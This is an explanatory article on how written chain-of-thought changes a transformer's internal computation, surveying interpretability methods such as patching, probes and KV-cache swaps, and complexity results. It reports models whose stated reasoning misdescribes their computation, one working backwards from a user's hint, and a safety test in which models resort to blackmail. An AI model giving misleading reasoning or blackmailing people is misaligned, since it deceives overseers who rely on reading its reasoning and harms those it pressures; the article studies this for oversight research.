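# How intermediate reasoning tokens change a transformer's internal computation

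## How a transformer answers directly and how it answers after writing steps

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It produces sentences by running repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Given the question 17 × 6 + 5, a transformer can produce "107" immediately, which is called a direct answer. It can also write "17 × 6 = 102" before giving the answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or written reasoning.

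Models often solve hard problems more reliably when they write out steps before answering, and researchers want to know what the extra text changes inside the network. This matters for AI safety because people oversee models by reading their written reasoning, for instance to catch a system that is cheating on its task. Such oversight works only to the extent that the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

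### The direct answer

The model first cuts the question into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Ignoring spaces, "17 × 6 + 5 =" is six tokens: 17, ×, 6, +, 5 and =. Llama models give a number such as 107 its own token, while Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025, *All for One*). So a Qwen model has to run three times to write 107, even when it answers directly. The example here follows a Llama-style model.

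Every token has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training. (Information about word order enters separately, in most current models during the attention step described below.) The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different components have room to store different information in it at the same time.

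A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information from one position to another. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, and turns the match scores into weights a(i, j) that add up to 1. Then it takes the weighted sum of the values:

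output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · value(j), summed over all positions j up to i

The attention head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. If a head at "=" puts nearly all its weight on "17", it copies information about 17 to the "=" position. Information only travels forward through the text, so the vector at "17" never receives anything about the 5 that comes after it.

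The second part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought that information into the vector.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the "=", by a matrix that yields one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

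p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / Σ exp(logit), summed over the vocabulary

A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. The program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. The correct token here is 107. The computation from embeddings to probabilities is one forward pass.

Researchers have mapped fairly well how trained models solve short arithmetic problems. Causal experiments in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo and colleagues, 2023) suggested that attention in the middle layers carries the numbers to the last token, where later MLPs produce the result. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found individual heads in Llama3-8B that each copy a single token of the problem to the last position.

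Mamidanna and colleagues tested how little of this information transfer between tokens the same model needs. They used sums of the form A + B + C, with numbers up to 100. In the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they removed each token's access to the particular numbers around it by replacing its vector with an average over many other sums containing the same token in the same place. They then let the last token read the others only in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers, after which the model had to compute the answer from that token alone. This stripped-down network still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Five of the 64 heads in those two layers were enough for about 95% accuracy, and three of the five attended to the first, second and third number respectively. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified two of those three heads by a different method,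 which is reasonable corroboration. However, the result is limited in scope, since the same stripped-down network failed almost completely when the sum was presented as a word problem about cookies.

None of those three-number sums included a multiplication. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to 17 × 6 + 5. It tested Llama 3.2-3B on 8,547 expressions with single-digit numbers, each mixing addition or subtraction with multiplication or division. The model answered 4,401 correctly, about half. For those, the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if the network had ended there. In 63.6% of cases, the intermediate result (the 9 in 2 + 3 × 3) was the top-scoring token at some layer in the second half of the network, and it always reached the top just after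 an MLP. Some of these cases may be trivial, since in an expression like (2 + 3) × 1 the intermediate result and the answer are the same number. Still, for 17 × 6 + 5, a representation of 102 probably forms at the "=" position partway up the network, and the layers above it have to add the 5.

### The same question with a written step

Now suppose the model responds to the question with "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = 107". It produces this one token at a time. After each forward pass the program appends the chosen token to the text, and the next pass predicts what follows. Most of these passes involve no arithmetic at all:

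| Written so far | Next token | What the pass has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 17 | a number from the question |
| 17 × 6 = | 102 | a product |
| 17 × 6 = 102, | 102 | the number just written |
| 17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = | 107 | a sum |

When the model answers directly, it has to do both the multiplication and the addition in one pass through its layers. Writing the steps gives each operation its own full pass, which loosens the limit that a fixed number of layers places on sequential computation. The second row is still a direct answer to a smaller question, though, and the text "17 × 6 = 102" gives the product but not how the network arrived at it.

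A transformer uses the same weights, the learned numbers that make up its embeddings, heads and MLPs, whether it answers directly or writes steps first. As it writes, its context grows but its weights don't change. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) built their experiments on this fact in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same word problems in two formats. One format began with a worked example that reasoned step by step, and the other began with an example that stated its answer immediately. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could line up the position where the model produces its number. Any difference inside the network at that position comes from the tokens before it.

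### How a written token affects later ones

Once "102" is on the page, it can influence the rest of the computation in two ways.

The first way a written token affects later computation is through its identity. The next forward pass looks up the embedding of "102" and feeds it in at the bottom of the network, where every layer can use it. Suppose the product forms in layer 20 at the "=" after "17 × 6". A later token can read it from that position only in layer 21 or above, because an attention head in a given layer reads other positions as they were on entering that layer. Writing the number out makes it available from the first layer. However, the embedding of "102" is the same whether the network computed the number, guessed it, or found it in the user's message, and it doesn't record the other candidates that had some probability.

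The second way is through the keys and values. Each layer computes a key and a value for "102" from the residual stream at that position, which by then contains information that attention gathered from earlier text. The program stores them in the KV cache, where heads at later positions read them. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that this saves computation because at each step the model computes keys and values only for the new token and reuses the rest. Later tokens add their own keys and values to the cache but cannot change those already stored for the question.

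Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that the KV cache is separate from the weights and grows with every token. Some recent models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, replace the cache in some of their layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that blends contributions from many tokens. In those layers, a later token cannot access the "102" position separately from the others.

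These two influences are ordinarily hard to separate because the text determines the cache. Pasting the same reasoning into a fresh session makes the network rebuild the same keys and values. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a setting where the two influences can be separated. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and continue with the block deleted from the cache. The summary's keys and values, which the network had computed while the full block was still readable, stayed in the cache. When the researchers kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their keys and values without the blocks, accuracy on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

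So identical text with a different cache gave clearly worse results. Some of the drop may be because the model had trained only with the first kind of cache, and because the lower figure comes from 8 runs per problem, compared with 64 for the higher one. A second test makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to these factors. The researchers hid a random five-digit code in a block and trained a simple classifier to read it from the stored keys and values of the following summary, whose text had nothing to do with the code. The classifier got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

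### Accuracy, computation and truthfulness

Discussions of written reasoning tend to run three questions together, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain-of-thought prompting produced large accuracy gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks the gains were much smaller, and accuracy sometimes fell.

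Reasoning tokens change the internal computation in a trivial sense, because different input tokens produce different vectors. Researchers want to know whether the answer also comes to depend on different components or positions. At the second "=" in the example, the attention heads could retrieve the written 102, or the model could redo the whole calculation from the question, starting with the 17 and the 6, without using the written 102. Both would produce 107, and a higher score would not show which occurred, so researchers rely on experiments that change something inside the network and measure the effect on the answer.

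The text a model writes doesn't always describe its computation accurately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59 directly, one internal path computed the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, its explanation instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written before an answer can also mislead, as when the same model worked backwards from a hint the user had supplied.

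Answering "yes" to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The final pass could use the written 102, and be more accurate because of it, even if the surrounding text misdescribes how the network found that number.

### Prompted reasoning, reasoning models and thinking switches

There are several ways to get a model to write steps, and they do not all allow the same comparison with direct answers. The oldest is prompted chain of thought, in which the user asks an ordinary model to work step by step or shows it a worked example. Dura and colleagues study only this method because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

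Reasoning models are trained further to write long chains of thought without such a prompt. A reasoning model therefore has different weights from the model it was trained from and also writes more tokens, so a difference between the two models may not be due only to writing the steps.

A third group of models can switch between a thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and a non-thinking mode, in which it omits the trace. *HRBench* (2026) defines a thinking mode more generally, as a setting for how many reasoning tokens may come before the answer. When Anthropic added such a switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it stressed that both settings use the same model. This seems to allow an ideal experiment, because the reasoning can be turned on or off while the weights stay the same.

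A model can still write reasoning steps in its visible response when its thinking mode is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports on three models trained from the same base, each on 80,000 examples. One was trained with reasoning, one without, and one to switch between the two modes. In non-thinking mode, the switchable model wrote much longer outputs than the model trained without reasoning and was also more accurate. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds the same problem in released models, whose non-thinking outputs still contain words typical of reflection. A non-thinking output is therefore a direct answer only if the visible response contains no reasoning steps, so a researcher has to check for them or force the model to start with the answer.

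Some of the strongest current models no longer let users compare direct answers with answers given after written steps. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's documentation. Requests to disable it in Claude Opus 5.5 return an error, though Anthropic still allows users to disable it in the smaller Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. Experiments on a network's internals need access to its weights anyway, so most use open models such as Llama and Qwen, where a researcher can set the context token by token.

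## How to test which internal parts an answer depends on

Researchers use two kinds of tool to investigate whether a model that has written "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 =" uses the written 102 or recalculates it from the question. Readouts translate the network's internal vectors into a form people can interpret, without changing the computation. Interventions change a vector, or cut a connection between positions, and measure the effect on the answer. Readouts take less compute, but only interventions can show that the answer depends on a particular vector or connection.

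### Readouts

The logit lens is the readout that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used to look for intermediate results, turning a middle layer's vector into token scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write it as

p = softmax(v · W)

where v is the vector, W is the matrix that normally produces the logits, and softmax is the name of the formula, given earlier, that turns logits into probabilities. If "102" comes out on top at layer 20, the vector there probably represents 102. The method is unreliable in early layers, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, add that it cannot detect computation in the attention patterns, or information stored in directions that W ignores. It also struggles with anything that no single token names, such as an intention to deceive.

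Direct logit attribution splits the final score into contributions from the model's components. The residual stream is a running sum, so the gap between two logits is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step before the output. A head's share of the gap between 107 and 110 is its output multiplied by the difference between the columns of W for those two tokens. This measures only what the head contributes directly to the output. If a head retrieves the 5 and a later MLP uses it, the method doesn't count that contribution, even if the answer depends on it.

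A probe is a small separate model trained to detect information in another model's vectors. To look for the product 102, a researcher collects vectors from the "=" position over thousands of problems, labels each with its true product, trains a linear classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Unlike the logit lens, the probe can pick up information in any direction, but this freedom can also make its results misleading. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a probe may succeed by detecting something correlated with its target instead of the target itself, and a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

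### Interventions

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher runs the model on an ordinary prompt, overwrites one component's output, and measures how much the answer's probability drops. The crudest replacement is zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an average over many prompts slightly better, because zero is not a special value for the network. Either way, ablation removes all the information in the component's output, including general facts such as that the text is arithmetic and the next token should be a number.

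Activation patching is more selective and needs two runs. The researcher saves the internal activity from a source prompt, such as "17 × 6 + 5 =", then runs the model on a similar destination prompt, "17 × 6 + 8 =", and replaces one chosen vector with the saved one. If the prediction moves from 110 towards 107, that vector carries information about the last number. Because both prompts contain 17 × 6, this pair can't show which components do the multiplication. To test those, the researcher needs a pair in which the 6 changes.

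An ordinary patch affects every later component. Path patching sends the patched value to only one of them and gives the others their original input. If a head copies the 5 to the "=" position, path patching can show whether the head raises the logit of 107 directly or only through an MLP in the next layer.

Attention blocking stops information from passing directly between two positions by setting the attention weight a(i, j) to zero, without editing the vectors directly. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used it on a three-layer transformer trained to reason in six internal vectors instead of words. When they stopped the answer position from attending to all six vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then reopened one position at a time. Reopening any one of the first four reasoning vectors restored most of the accuracy, but reopening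 either marker did not. Blocked information can still arrive indirectly, through a third position that has already copied it.

Replacing KV cache entries may be the most natural way to test reasoning traces, since the model can access earlier tokens only through that cache when it processes later ones. Brauer and colleagues ran models on pairs of matched questions, each followed by meaningless filler tokens, and transplanted the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one run to the other. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) swaps the keys, which affect how much attention a position receives, separately from the values, which hold the information that attention copies.

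In Ding and colleagues' standard problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 balls. The model again reasons in internal vectors. The researchers take the cache entries for those reasoning positions from another problem, in which 11 red balls remain, and insert them into the run on Alice's problem. If the entries store the number of red balls left, the answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19. In two small models based on GPT-2, when only the values were replaced, the expected new answer ranked above the alternatives at least 99.6% of the time on problems like this. Replacing only the keys had much less effect.

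### Scoring a patch

Researchers usually report a patch as the share of the lost behaviour that it restores. They call the run with the behaviour "clean" and the run without it "corrupted":

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the measure is the logit of 107 minus the logit of 110. With invented numbers, this margin is +4 for "17 × 6 + 5 =" and −2 for "17 × 6 + 8 =". Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the margin from −2 to +2.5, so

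recovery = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The recovery score can mislead, though. If a patch damages the network so badly that it no longer prefers either answer, the margin goes to 0 and the recovery is 2/6, or 0.33, even though the patch carried no information about 107. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits to see whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell. They still trust logit differences more than probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, and accuracy doesn't reflect contributions too small to change the top answer.

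For reasoning, the clean run can be the one with written steps and the corrupted run the one that answers directly. Dura and colleagues do this, measuring the margin between the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. The score's denominator is then the amount the written steps added to that margin. When they added almost nothing, a tiny change produces a very large score. This is one reason to report a second measure, and Dura and colleagues also compare the probabilities of all tokens.

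*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a different score, (p − p′) / p′, where p and p′ are the probabilities of the model's original answer before and after the patch. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives 3, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.01 gives 79. This score identifies sensitive positions, but it measures only the drop in the original answer's probability, so a patch that makes the model output nonsense can also score highly.

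### A readable value may be unused

A probe can read a value at positions where patching doesn't restore the answer, as Liang and Pan found in a small model trained to multiply and add numbers in sequence. Their trained probe could read the intermediate result with near certainty at all six reasoning positions. They then changed an early input so that the model got the answer wrong, and patched in vectors from the correct run. Patching the marker just before the reasoning could restore accuracy completely. Patching the first reasoning position restored about 80%, the second about 70%, and later positions none.

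The patching result doesn't quite agree with the blocking experiment, in which the third and fourth positions were useful too. This is probably because a patch corrects one position while the answer still depends on the wrong value at the others. So the patching result doesn't prove that the third and fourth positions are unused, but it shows that a probe alone would have made all six positions look equally important.

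A failed probe is also weak evidence that a position is irrelevant. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count shapes. In the middle layers, patching the shapes' positions changed the count, even though probes read the total from those positions much less accurately than in the final layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the same positions had no effect.

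Researchers can test a probe by removing the direction it uses and checking whether the model's output changes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tried this in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and mazes, and the effect was comparable to removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for probes. The model's output was sensitive to some of the features a probe relied on, and removing those flipped the output far more often than removing random features or features that only the probe relied on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) works in the right order. It first trains a probe to read the final answer before any reasoning appears, then pushes the residual stream along the probe's direction and checks that the answer changes.

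### Necessary or sufficient

Patching can go in either direction. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the original activity was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two experiments aren't symmetric.

To write 107 from "102 + 5 =", the model needs both numbers. If the corrupted prompt changes both, restoring only the 5 doesn't bring back 107, but damaging either number in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If the model can get the 102 either by reading it in the text or by recomputing it from the question, restoring either route is enough to recover the 102, and damaging only one has no visible effect.

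| The answer needs | Restore one part in a failing run | Damage one part in a working run |
|---|---|---|
| both parts | still fails | fails |
| either part | recovers | still works |

A component may contribute to an answer even if ablating it leaves the answer intact, because another component may supply the same information or compensate for the loss. Patching a vector late in the network can restore the answer without revealing how the earlier layers produced it, because the vector already reflects the computation in all of those layers.

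Ding and colleagues test for both sufficiency and necessity. They count a part of the cache as sufficient if transplanting it makes the new answer win at least 80% of the time, while transplanting the main competing part does so no more than 25% of the time. They count it as fully necessary only if replacing its entries with ones from an unrelated but similar problem lowers the original answer's win rate by at least 50 percentage points, and replacing an equal amount elsewhere lowers it much less. One GPT-2 model passed both tests, with the original answer's win rate falling to 21% after the replacement. The other passed only the sufficiency test. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the sufficiency test alone would not have distinguished the two models.

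### Why reasoning traces are harder to test

The prompts "17 × 6 + 5 =" and "17 × 6 + 8 =" have the same number of tokens, so every vector in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. But a run with written steps has dozens or thousands of positions that a direct run lacks, and the positions in two traces for the same question rarely line up either. The relevant information may also be spread over many tokens, each with a small effect. The most serious problem is that the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so one early change can alter all the text that follows.

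One remedy is to replay a fixed trace: the researcher supplies the same reasoning text each time instead of letting the model write its own, changes something, and records the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers in one step, then appends "The final result is" to force an immediate answer. It runs the test once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. The second run is useful because a step can look unimportant only because the earlier steps already determine the answer.

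For long chains, Li and colleagues use the fact that the probability of a fully correct solution is a product:

p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

Here x is the question, each r is a step and y is the answer. A failure therefore begins at a particular step. The logit lens and ablation are applied at the first wrong token, so the analysis covers one ordinary next-token prediction instead of hundreds of tokens.

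Replay keeps the positions aligned but prevents the later text from changing in response to an edit. If a researcher changes the first product in the example to 103 and keeps the rest, the text becomes "17 × 6 = 103, 102 + 5 =", and the model may well still answer 107 by using the unchanged 102. The first step could have mattered even so, because a model free to continue from "17 × 6 = 103" might have written "103 + 5 = 108" or corrected the mistake.

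A second remedy is to patch from many reasoning tokens into a single answer position. Dura and colleagues did this for each reasoning token, layer and head in turn, inserting the head's output just after "The answer is" in the direct run. Even with a model of only half a billion parameters, this took about 30 seconds per reasoning token on one graphics processor. No single head changed the output much, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the strongest heads for each group and patched them all at once.

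*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies the whole residual-stream vector of one reasoning token, rather than separate heads, into the last prompt position of a direct run and records whether the answer becomes correct. The destination also matters. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* tried every pairing of source and destination position, across all layers, on 64 school mathematics problems to find the most sensitive destination. When both runs contain reasoning, Ding and colleagues match positions by counting backwards from the end of each run.

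These many-to-one patches test only sufficiency. They can show that a reasoning state contains something useful to the direct run, but not that the reasoning run used that state for its answer. Testing hundreds of states per question also makes it more likely that at least one patch succeeds by chance, so the success rate means little without a comparison using states from unrelated questions.

The third remedy is to have the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a trace before a chosen sentence, generate 100 new continuations, and compare the outcomes with those that follow when the sentence stays. Their main scenario is a safety test in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. At first, every type of sentence seemed about equally important, because the model often wrote a removed idea again a few lines later. Macar and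 colleagues then kept removing the idea until it no longer reappeared. Sentences that planned the blackmail now had a noticeably larger effect than the others, and statements about self-preservation had almost none.

They also compared sentences written by hand, or taken from other traces, with sentences the model itself might have produced at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often blackmail occurred. Sentences with a similar meaning from the model's own resampled text had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Studies that rely on hand-edited traces can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is, at least in decision-making scenarios like this one.

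*Thought Anchors* (2025) scores sentences by forcing an immediate answer, which shows the answer the model would output at that point, and by resampling, which includes the sentence's effect on all the later text. Neither method identifies the heads or layers involved, so a researcher has to combine them with patching or ablation to find those.

### Controls

Removing parts of a network usually does some harm, so a drop in accuracy needs to be compared with the drop from removing other parts. Dura and colleagues zeroed the heads that their patching method had selected, and accuracy with written steps fell from 65.6% to 0%. Zeroing randomly chosen heads cut accuracy to 37.5%. Zeroing heads selected for their response to random noise, a method that presumably favours fragile heads, cut it to 12.5%. With only 32 problems, the difference between 0% and 12.5% is four correct answers. The heads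 selected by patching probably do matter for reasoning, but much of the damage isn't specific to reasoning.

Another check is to take the activity from the reasoning trace of an unrelated problem. When Dura and colleagues did this, the patch still moved the direct run towards its reasoning counterpart, though less than activity from the same problem did. Part of what the heads carry must therefore be general, perhaps the format of a worked solution, and only the rest can be about the particular numbers. Ding and colleagues also use source problems that share only the final answer with the intended one. If those worked equally well, the patch would only be supplying a ready-made answer.

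The rest of the same region can also be a good control. In problems that add two facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 filler positions where the logit lens had often shown the first fact. This raised the other run's answer 65 places in the ranking of possible tokens, compared with 70 when they transplanted the whole filler region. Transplanting the remaining 41 positions raised it by only 12.

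Finally, a result should hold on examples that were not used to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect also appears on held-out examples. Few studies of reasoning traces meet that standard yet.

### States the network never reaches by itself

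Drawing conclusions from any intervention requires assuming that the altered network still works roughly like the original. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common intervention methods often produce vectors unlike any that arise naturally. These vectors are sometimes harmless, because the unusual part has no effect on later layers, but they can also activate a mechanism that is normally inactive.

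*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how patching a single direction, instead of a whole vector, can change the answer through a route the network never uses. The direction may be a mixture of two others: one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but hardly varies in ordinary use. Patching the mixture uses variation in the first to change the second, which changes the answer as predicted.

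To measure how often an intervention produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which of 1.4 million interventions had produced the expected answer through them.

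One way to spot false successes is to hold each later neuron (a single unit of an MLP) within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision survives. This worked better than checking how far the altered vector lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural vector was worse than chance at spotting the false successes in every model.

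In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only for a search method that Liu and Chen had barred from using the direction that normally carries the information. False successes therefore seem rare for plain patching between similar prompts, but a serious risk when an optimiser searches for a direction that works. The test often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures may be underestimates.

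Both tasks involved a single prediction with no reasoning. Copying a reasoning token's vector into a direct run is probably a bigger departure from an ordinary run, because the surrounding text contains no reasoning. The same caution applies to swapping keys without their values. Ding and colleagues point out that an ordinary run would never produce this mixture, so the failure of a keys-only swap doesn't show that keys are irrelevant.

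### Whether a circuit for right answers explains wrong ones

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by keeping its components, ablating the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. They mainly studied GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is Mary. The model gets fewer than 1% of these wrong, so the errors barely affect an average score.

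One circuit found by hand and three found by automated methods matched the model's answers on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit restored about 96% of the model's average logit margin but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit usually gave the correct answer where the full model failed. This means it included the parts needed to do the task correctly but left out whatever was interfering with them.

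The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits preserve right answers better than wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in a Gemma model were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections still preserved 80.3% of the right choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors may also tend to be near-ties, which any small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on the science questions shrank. In one Llama circuit, agreement on right answers fell to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong ones. For the sentences about John and Mary, the gap persisted in every configuration, so near-ties can't fully explain it there.

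Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by adding 63 combinations of head and position to the hand-built circuit. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

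Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. Replacing that information with what the heads would have carried for the word "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Path patching traced much of the effect to heads that normally stop the model from repeating the first person's name.

All of these tests used direct answers a single token long. They matter for reasoning because researchers must find the source of a wrong direct answer before they can show that written steps bypass it. A circuit found on questions the model answers correctly may not contain that source.

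## What written steps add beyond extra token positions

When a model writes "17 × 6 = 102" before answering, it gains extra token positions, each processed by every layer, and it also receives the intermediate result as input. Either could explain why written steps help. To separate the two effects, researchers place filler tokens with no task content, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Filler adds positions without recording intermediate results.

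### The limit on sequential computation

The vector h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) is the token's embedding. Layer l computes h(i, l) from h(i, l − 1) and, through attention, from the vectors h(j, l − 1) at earlier positions j. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) includes this dependence in its formal definition of a transformer.

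Now count the longest chain of layers, each using the result of the one before, that leads to a given vector:

depth(i, 0) = 0

depth(i, l) = 1 + the largest depth(j, l − 1) over all positions j up to i

The solution is depth(i, l) = l at every position, so after L layers the chain is L layers long, however many tokens the text has. Adding a hundred dots after the question gives the network a hundred more positions to compute in parallel, but doesn't lengthen the chain.

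A written token does lengthen it, because the program chooses the token from the output of the last layer and feeds it in at the first. The new embedding therefore already sits at the end of a chain of L layers, and its own pass adds another L. After T written tokens, the answer can come at the end of a chain of

(T + 1) × L layers

When a 32-layer Llama model answers 17 × 6 + 5 directly, it computes the answer through 32 layers in sequence. If it first writes "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 =", which is ten tokens long, generating those tokens and then 107 takes 11 passes through the model. The computation behind 107 can then run through 11 × 32 = 352 layers in sequence.

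That figure is a ceiling, since most of the passes only copy something. The token also carries little information from one pass to the next. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it is chosen from has thousands of numbers. Some researchers feed back a vector instead of a token, an approach that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares with written steps. The KV cache carries far more information than the token, but it doesn't extend the chain of sequential computation, because layer l at a later position still reads from layer l − 1. A token extends the chain only if it depends on what the network computed. If a model writes 25 dots by itself, each dot is fed back in like any other token, but it would have been a dot whatever the network had computed.

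### What the theorems prove

Whether 32 layers are too few depends on the problem. Theorists study this by letting the input grow while the transformer's depth stays fixed. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that Boolean circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer directly inside TC⁰.

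Working out where five cups end up after a long series of shuffles is a simple problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Each shuffle is trivial, but most theorists believe that no gate network of fixed depth and reasonable size can combine arbitrarily many of them. If they are right, filler can't help even in principle, because padding the question with a polynomial number of dots makes the network wider but no deeper, so it is still in TC⁰.

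Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, gave an early proof that written steps can overcome such limits. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every size, but one that writes out the steps can. They also proved positive results for dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by working through a table of smaller ones.

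Merrill and Sabharwal generalised this by asking how many steps a transformer needs:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most what a machine with about log n memory can solve |
| about n | at least everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

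They found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help, so a very short chain of thought may add little in theory.

Their proof shows how a network can use its own text as memory. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape of cells. It writes one token per machine step, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. To continue, the network has to work out which cell the head is on and then find the token that last wrote there. The head's cell number x is the sum of all its moves, but attention computes averages, so position i only has x/i. Another position j has x/j for the same cell, and the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash:

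φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

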